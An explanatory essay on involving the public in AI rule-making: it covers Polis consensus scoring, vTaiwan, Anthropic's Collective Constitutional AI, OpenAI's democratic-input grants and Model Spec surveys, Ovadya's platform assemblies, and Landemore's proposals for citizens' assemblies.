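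| Statement | Agree in group of 80 | Agree in group of 20 | Total support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 (90%) | 4 (20%) | 76% | 73/82 × 5/22 ≈ 0.20 |
| B | 56 (70%) | 13 (65%) | 69% | 57/82 × 14/22 ≈ 0.44 |

Statement A would win an ordinary vote, but statement B has more than twice the score. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, explains in *Group Informed Consensus* that one small group united against a statement can keep its score low even if everyone else supports it. This scoring is meant to prevent a "tyranny of the majority".

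Scores can be compared only within a single conversation, because they depend on the number of groups. A statement supported by 80% of every group scores about 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five.

This measure of common ground can also reward uneven support. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) considers two groups, of 70 and 30 people, and a statement that 60 of the 100 support. Leaving aside the added 1 and 2, the statement scores 0.36 if 60% of each group agrees, but 0.43 if all 30 people in the small group and only 30 of the 70 in the large one agree. A statement with the same total support can therefore rank higher after losing its majority in the larger group.

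Blair and colleagues, who include Ariel Procaccia, one of the people OpenAI thanked in its call, suggest dropping the fixed groups. To score a statement, their method takes every other statement in turn, splits the voters by whether they approve of it, and measures support for the original statement on both sides. It then averages the results. In their tests, this score was much less sensitive to missing votes than the Polis score.

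### The case for Polis and its limits

Polis can handle far more people than an assembly. The largest conversation in Gelauff's data, run in 2018 by the German left-wing movement Aufstehen, had 33,547 participants, who cast more than two million votes. The developers argue that leaving out replies limits trolling and keeps people on topic. They also hoped that seeing what they had in common with the other side would help people settle disputes. That is plausible, but Small and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that nobody had yet studied how showing people the map affects their behavior.

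Participants choose whether to take part, so a Polis result can't show what share of the public holds an opinion. In Gelauff's data, the median first visit lasted about four minutes, and fewer than one in ten participants are known to have come back. Participants don't have to give reasons for their votes or answer objections. In vTaiwan, people exchanged arguments at the meeting, where most speakers represented an organization.

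The organizers also keep more control than the open format suggests. They wrote a median of 23 opening statements, and in the typical open-ended conversation they rejected 30% of the statements that participants submitted. Polis doesn't tell participants when their statements are rejected.

Bland statements are another problem. About 82% of the statements in Gelauff's data drew more agreement than disagreement. This may be partly because Polis is designed to show people popular statements more often. After ten votes, a statement that everyone agreed with gets 121 times the priority of one that everyone disagreed with, other things being equal. Polis did not have this feature at the time of the Uber conversation. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) argues that broad approval means more when the issue matters to the discussion, which the Polis score doesn't measure.

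### Did half of Taiwan take part?

Join, a government website best known for petitions, has reached far more people than vTaiwan. Small and colleagues wrote that half of Taiwan's citizens subscribed to Join, a figure people often wrongly attribute to vTaiwan. The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan* likewise credits Join with reaching more than half the population, and gives a figure of just over 200,000 for vTaiwan, less than 1% of Taiwan's 23.5 million people. Join is much less deliberative than vTaiwan. The government has to respond to any petition with 5,000 supporters, but the people who sign it have little discussion with each other.

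The same page says that a government unit runs vTaiwan and that officials must take part. But Bertelsmann Stiftung describes vTaiwan as a g0v project and says the government can refuse to discuss its issues. Devine and colleagues, whose team included vTaiwan members, also call it a civil society community, so Bertelsmann Stiftung is probably right.

The government's freedom to refuse has held vTaiwan back. vTaiwan handled about thirty issues, including online alcohol sales, on which the finance ministry's talks had stalled for years. But MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) already reported that politics was keeping it from wider use. By 2022, Bertelsmann Stiftung found that officials used it mainly for digital policy and that Join was becoming more prominent. OpenAI's grant gave the volunteers a new project in 2023 but did not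 restore their role in lawmaking.

### From taxis to AI rules

vTaiwan worked on that project, Recursive Public, with Chatham House and the AI Objectives Institute, a research organization. They recruited 528 people internationally, including 327 through a youth network, and 212 in Taiwan. In the international group, 52% lived in the UK, about 65% were men and 52% worked in or around AI. Devine and colleagues defend such groups on the "voices in the room" principle, but applying it requires checking who is missing.

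The team began by asking the international group what the priorities for governing AI should be. Of 389 statements, 307 reached at least 70% agreement and 171 reached at least 90%. One popular statement was that people need to be educated about the benefits and limits of generative AI (77 agreed and 3 disagreed). The team then asked the youth group one of OpenAI's questions, whether answers about women's and LGBTQ rights should vary with location. Only 2 of 51 statements reached 70% agreement.

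The youth group's votes were also hard to turn into a rule. The group voted 207 to 55 against giving different answers on women's rights in different countries, but agreed by 144 to 106 that AI tools in very religious countries should reflect those traditions. Participants in Meta's forum, who discussed a similar question, supported using local views as long as those views didn't conflict with human rights. A Polis user could have proposed that condition too, but the process didn't require anyone to reconcile the two votes. Only the Taiwan group followed the online stage with a meeting, which about 40 people attended. The team acknowledged that it lacked a robust link to a decision, which parliament had traditionally provided in vTaiwan.

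In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project and used Polis to ask a representative sample of about 1,000 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues report in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that the participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned statements with high consensus scores into a list of principles and trained an experimental model on them. About half of the list overlapped with the one Anthropic had written itself. The model showed less bias across nine social categories than one trained on Anthropic's list, and did about as well on language and mathematics. Anthropic later drew on this work for one principle, on disability rights, in its Claude 3 models. The representative sample addressed self-selection, but the participants still voted without talking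 to each other.

Some governments have combined open consultation with a lottery. In 2022, Austria ran five Polis conversations, with more than 5,000 participants in total, alongside a national climate assembly. In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry, then under Tang, sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers and selected about 450 volunteers who resembled the population. They met in small groups on an online platform developed at Stanford to discuss how to use AI against false information and fraud. This process was closer to Fishkin's method than to the Uber consultation.

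### AI agents that deliberate for people

Sam Altman's idea that AI could "just chat with everybody" would remove the need for people to talk to each other at all. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested something like it at Google DeepMind in November 2026. They asked 746 Americans to help divide a budget among four priorities on an AI safety topic. On privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. Each person tried three methods, in random order:

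- In direct discussion, the person debated with four AI agents playing other people.
- With a "pluralistic agent", an AI interviewed the person and then debated on their behalf.
- With a single AI, the model interviewed the person and wrote the policy without any debate.

Participants who compared the three methods on a ten-point scale rated direct discussion 7.6 on average, the agent 6.9 and the single AI, which is closest to Altman's idea, 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that the agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from a questionnaire participants filled in after each method. The figure is nearer 58% when based on participants' direct comparison of the three methods, and about 40% when based on ratings they gave during the process.

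Participants generally felt that their agent represented them accurately, though one felt the agent had been "steamrolled". They changed their own budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points when an agent spoke for them, slightly less than the 15.4 points in direct discussion.

In nearly 6,000 simulated debates, an agent had more influence on the budget if its user told it to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Claude was the most influential of the five models tested, and Mistral the least. A person could therefore gain influence by giving better instructions or picking a better model. Of the human participants, 80% were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation.

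Anthis and colleagues also had a problem with bland agreement. When they asked agents in earlier trials to write a policy in words, the agents agreed at the first opportunity every time. The researchers switched to budgets because more money for one priority meant less for another.

Even in the "direct" discussions, participants never debated another person. When the researchers asked them whether they would prefer an agent or a discussion with other people, they split evenly.

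## Assemblies convened by companies: Ovadya's platform democracy and what OpenAI changed

In the Belfer Center's *Towards Platform Democracy* (2021), Aviv Ovadya proposed that social media companies such as Facebook and YouTube hand some of their hardest decisions to citizens' assemblies. These companies' rules affect what billions of people can post and see.

Ovadya thought that neither chief executives nor politicians were well placed to set those rules. Chief executives have a business to protect, while politicians have an interest in rules that help them stay in power, and the US constitution prevents the government from making many decisions about speech. Companies also have a selfish reason to let others decide. Ovadya noticed that executives often don't want the responsibility, because whatever they decide about a subject such as political advertising will anger somebody powerful.

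Letting all users vote had already failed at Facebook. In 2009 the company promised to follow the result of user votes on its terms if at least 30% of active users took part, but fewer than 1% did. In 2012 it held a vote on changes that included abolishing the votes. About 88% of voters were opposed, but turnout was again below 1%, so Facebook made the changes.

Ovadya thinks giving each user more settings wouldn't solve the problem either. Few people change their settings, and those most drawn to extreme material often look for it. A user who chooses to see fewer sensational posts still has to live with the effects of those posts on everyone else.

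### An assembly on Facebook's political ads

In Ovadya's main example, an assembly considers which political ads Facebook should allow in the United States and how precisely advertisers should be able to target them. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, would first pay a fixed sum to a neutral organization experienced in running assemblies. Paying in advance would make it harder for Facebook to cut the budget if the discussion went against it.

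Zuckerberg would also announce beforehand what Facebook would do with the results. It could promise to adopt every recommendation with more than 70% support, to explain in detail why it was refusing any with more than 50%, or both. Suppose it made both promises to an assembly of 100 people. If 74 members voted to ban targeting by religion, Facebook would have to ban it. If 58 voted to limit how many ads a campaign could buy, Facebook could refuse but would have to explain why in detail. It would not have to respond to a proposal with 45 votes.

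The organizer would then invite politicians, civil society groups, academics and Facebook staff to argue for the policies they preferred. It would ask American users, and possibly nonusers affected by the ads, to volunteer, and would choose about 100 of them by lottery. These members would spend one to three weekends learning about the issue and at least one more discussing it in small groups. They could call extra witnesses and rewrite proposals before voting on each one. Ovadya thought the process could take less than three months.

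The neutral organizer makes it harder for the company to steer the discussion, for instance by choosing friendly witnesses. Because the company commits in advance, it also can't as easily adopt only the results it finds convenient. But the members cannot enforce that commitment, and President Macron's retreat from his promise to the French climate convention shows how much a sponsor can take back.

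The 70% threshold is also demanding. Under it, Ireland's government could have rejected the Assembly's 64% vote for abortion without restriction as to reasons, as long as it explained why.

The company would also choose the question, so Facebook could ask an assembly about political ads and never ask one about its use of personal data. Ovadya suggested that an independent body could pick the issues instead, perhaps one like Facebook's Oversight Board, a panel of experts that rules on whether particular posts should stay up.

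### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI named Platform Assemblies in its call and had Ovadya as an adviser, so it certainly knew this design. Farrell and Han, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, also credit ideas like Landemore's about lotteries and deliberation with inspiring AI companies to fund research on democracy. Yet the call asked for something quite different from a platform assembly:

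| Process | Who takes part | What they do | What happens to the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland's assembly on abortion | 99 citizens drawn by lottery, and a chair | Question witnesses and deliberate over five weekends | Parliament considers it, then voters decide |
| America in One Room | 526 randomly sampled voters | Deliberate for a long weekend, with a survey before and after | Researchers publish the change in opinion |
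| vTaiwan on Uber | Close to 2,000 volunteers | Vote on statements online, before a meeting of the main parties | Government ratifies the points of agreement |
| Platform assembly | About 100 people drawn by lottery | Learn and deliberate over at least two weekends | Company adopts it or explains its refusal |
| OpenAI's call | At least 500 people for each team | Follow the team's own design, preferably online | Team publishes a report and code, and OpenAI promises nothing |

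OpenAI wanted many participants and online methods because it hoped to build a "more global, and more ambitious process" on the results. This left less time and support for each participant. A $100,000 grant comes to $200 per person for 500 people, or $1,000 per person for an assembly of 100, before the team pays its staff or builds any software. Fishkin brought 526 people together in Dallas, but no team could have paid for 500 flights and hotel rooms with this grant.

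OpenAI acknowledged that online discussion might lose some of the benefits of meeting in person. The loss may be small if people still talk to each other. Landemore told Democracy Technologies, a publication on digital participation, that many participants in Meta's first forum, who met online in groups of 8 to 12, asked for each other's email addresses. She also described a global climate assembly in 2021, whose 100 members included a Brazilian seamstress and an Afghan shepherd. Software alone would have excluded the members who couldn't read or use a tablet, so the organizers needed teams on location to help them.

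The schedule gave teams 14 weeks, from selection on 14 July to a public report on 20 October. This is close to Ovadya's three months, but he assumed an experienced organizer using an established method. OpenAI's teams had to build a prototype, recruit people to try it, and write up the results in that time.

OpenAI limited the call to model behavior, which let it test recommendations on its models but excluded most of its business decisions. Ovadya's example would have let an assembly restrict a product that Facebook sells. A team working within OpenAI's limits could recommend how ChatGPT should discuss an election, but not whether OpenAI should release a new model before one.

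OpenAI also said the answers mattered less than improvements in the process. That makes sense for a research program, and a company would be reckless to bind itself to the results of ten untested prototypes. But a trial without commitment can't test the hardest part of Ovadya's proposal, which is whether a company will carry out a recommendation it dislikes. Participants may also put less effort into a question if they know nobody plans to use their answer.

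OpenAI warned about participation washing and asked applicants to address it. A team could recruit fairly and report honestly, but only OpenAI could give the results any influence, so an advance commitment on how it would use them would have been a better safeguard. OpenAI was at least open about not making one. The charge of participation washing would therefore be fair only if it later presented the experiments as public approval for its rules.

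### What the experiments found

OpenAI's January 2024 review gives some evidence on whether the borrowed ideas work for questions about AI. One team, Collective Dialogues, produced guidelines with American participants on subjects including vaccine information. Every guideline had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. This fits the hope, shared by Fishkin and the developers of Polis, that a good process can find common ground between opposing groups.

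Another division may have mattered more than party. In every session, the same team found a small group who thought it was wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and who strongly disagreed with the outcomes of majority voting. One of the most popular clauses, with 85% support on average, was that the policy should be updated regularly, which people can accept without agreeing on what the policy should be.

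Many teams found that opinions changed often, even from one day to the next. Supporters of deliberation want people to change their minds after hearing good arguments, but daily changes make it hard to know which answer a company should follow. Some of these changes may be noise, since people who have never considered a question may not have a settled view to report. OpenAI concluded that a process should be thorough enough to find values that rarely change, and sensitive or frequent enough to catch real shifts.

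Some teams' online recruits also leaned optimistic about AI, so high approval may partly reflect who took part.

Two teams, Collective Dialogues and Deliberation at Scale, found that participants had more faith in the public's ability to help guide AI after a deliberation session. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to repeat the exercise, but it doesn't show that their recommendations were good.

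### The 2025 survey

After the grants, OpenAI set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models. The team's work contributed to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. When OpenAI released a version in early 2025, it said that pilot studies had "directly informed some modifications", though the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

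OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports on a larger effort. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English. Each person looked at 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choices.

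OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with this model about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support for the Model Spec than it seems. OpenAI chose the prompts and did not ask participants to read the document. It also acknowledged that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data. The model's rankings may therefore have matched participants' partly because of that training, and not because the Model Spec reflected their views.

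Participants did all of this alone. They also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*). Other participants never saw these additions, whereas Polis users vote on one another's statements. On a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include relevant Islamic context. In an assembly, the people who favored those two criteria could have argued about them. Here, the researchers used a language model and human review to produce short lists of compatible criteria. They acknowledge that these lists often reflect the dominant views among participants.

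OpenAI's researchers turned the main disagreements into proposed changes, sometimes by reading the responses and sometimes by having an AI model look for patterns in them. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest, partly because looser rules might allow large-scale political manipulation. It didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

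OpenAI published some of its reasons for not adopting changes, which is a little like Ovadya's requirement to explain refusals. But OpenAI had not committed to a threshold beforehand, and it was responding to its own researchers' proposals instead of recommendations that participants had voted on. It acknowledged that participants had judged each issue without weighing it against others, and said future methods should give them more context and more time to deliberate. It also wanted more deliberation and expert advice before making bigger changes.

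One advantage of this survey over the grants was that it changed the rules. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the September 2025 Model Spec included several improvements based on the Collective Alignment work.

### Did the public shape the October 2026 Model Spec?

OpenAI's staff write the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes, dozens of employees have contributed text, and staff from across the company approve the final version. It also credits many changes since the first release to public feedback, some of it from "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs". But OpenAI's notes on the updates of October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026 don't mention any such efforts.

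On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a major reorganization of the Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the document, sets the boundaries, and will keep improving it as it learns from research, use and feedback. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, adds that after publishing the document, OpenAI asked the public where they disagreed with the new balance. Neither account mentions a survey or an assembly. Some wording from the 2025 survey may have survived, but there is no sign that the public helped choose the five values.

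The new version gives individual users more say than it gives the public as a whole. Constantin reports that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change. For matters such as tone, this is probably better than an assembly, since people with different tastes can each have what they want. It works less well where one person's choice affects others. If a campaign asks a model to write thousands of personalized political messages, the recipients have no control over the model's settings. Ovadya made the same objection to personal controls on social media.

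### How much power each process transfers

Ovadya later worked with researchers from several universities and companies on a scale for judging such efforts, which they took partly from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. *Democratic AI is Possible* calls them Democracy Levels and defines six:

- **Level 0:** the company decides alone.
- **Level 1:** the company runs a public process when it wants to, chooses the question, and uses the results as it sees fit.
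- **Level 2:** the process produces complete rules, which take effect unless the company changes or vetoes them under a procedure or criteria set in advance.
- **Level 3:** the rules bind the company, as long as they are feasible.
- **Level 4:** binding processes start automatically under certain conditions, for example whenever the company is about to release a new model.
- **Level 5:** the public also controls when and how these processes run, through a system of checks and balances.

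Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's 2023 experiment with Polis at Level 1. They mention OpenAI's grants but don't assign them a level. By their definitions, the grants belong at Level 0 or at most Level 1, since OpenAI was mainly looking for methods. The 2025 survey is at Level 1. A platform assembly would reach Level 3 for recommendations with more than 70% support, if the company kept its word. For recommendations with 50% to 70% support, it would fall between Levels 1 and 2, because the company could refuse for any reason it was willing to publish.

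A process can be at a high level without being democratic. The Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts are at Level 4, but its members are experts who weren't chosen to represent Facebook's users. Ovadya and colleagues also warn that a company can do harm by binding itself to a process whose participants are uninformed or unrepresentative.

This supports OpenAI's caution in 2023, when its teams had new software and unusually optimistic recruits. But OpenAI didn't say in its call how good a process would have to be before it would follow the decisions, and two years later it still decided which results to use.

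### Should companies run these processes at all?

OpenAI called its efforts "complements rather than substitutes" for government regulation. Ovadya and colleagues make a similar case for involving AI companies. They argue that these companies understand their systems better than governments do, can act faster, and operate across borders, and that some governments are not very democratic. Their argument is persuasive for questions such as how a chatbot should discuss religion, which many people would not want a government to settle.

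It is less reassuring when there is little regulation to complement. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) criticizes American AI policy as a series of private deals between executives and officials. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building a body to coordinate safety testing and incident reporting, modeled on the organization through which US stockbrokers regulate themselves. But Austin points out that the AI companies' body, unlike the stockbrokers' organization, has no federal agency overseeing it.

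Landemore has become more critical of company-run processes since advising OpenAI. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023), published within four weeks of the call, argued for using lotteries to govern AI. Landemore later told Democracy Technologies that the people behind the companies' projects meant well, but that the companies' incentives were "completely misaligned with the common good". She noted that Meta had cut its forum from about 6,000 participants to 1,500 when it turned to AI, and expected it to stop if the forums didn't pay. She thought this kind of work would need public money.

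Meta hasn't stopped, but its forum on AI glasses in November 2025 had only 319 participants.

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), Landemore wrote that OpenAI's program "never amounted to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support". She told Sam Altman to "finish what you started". Under her three-stage plan, AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask people around the world what they want from AI, because no government can reach a billion people so quickly. People would then discuss the resulting draft with each other online. Finally, local and national assemblies would send their conclusions to a global citizens' assembly, which could change or replace the draft.

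This gives the companies an important role despite their incentives. Landemore accepts that chatbot users don't represent humanity and that the models summarizing their answers have biases. She relies on the later stages to correct these faults, and wants the United Nations to convene the last one. The danger is that those stages never happen and the companies' draft becomes the final version.

In September she and Audrey Tang turned to how fast AI companies should develop more powerful models. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just agreed that the pace should slow, but each company and country fears that its rivals will carry on. Landemore and Tang compare them to hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Each would rather share the stag, but will run after a hare if they expect the others to leave. The companies had promised to let outside evaluators inspect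 their systems. Landemore and Tang argue that this can't reassure a rival, because the companies bring in the evaluators and define the limits they apply. They therefore want a citizens' assembly independent of both the companies and national governments.

Independence would remove the conflict of interest, but also the main attraction of Ovadya's design, which is that someone with the power to carry out the recommendations has promised to do so. Landemore's August plan suggests that companies and countries that ignored a global agreement could lose access to joint safety research or computer chips, but other companies and governments would have to impose those penalties.
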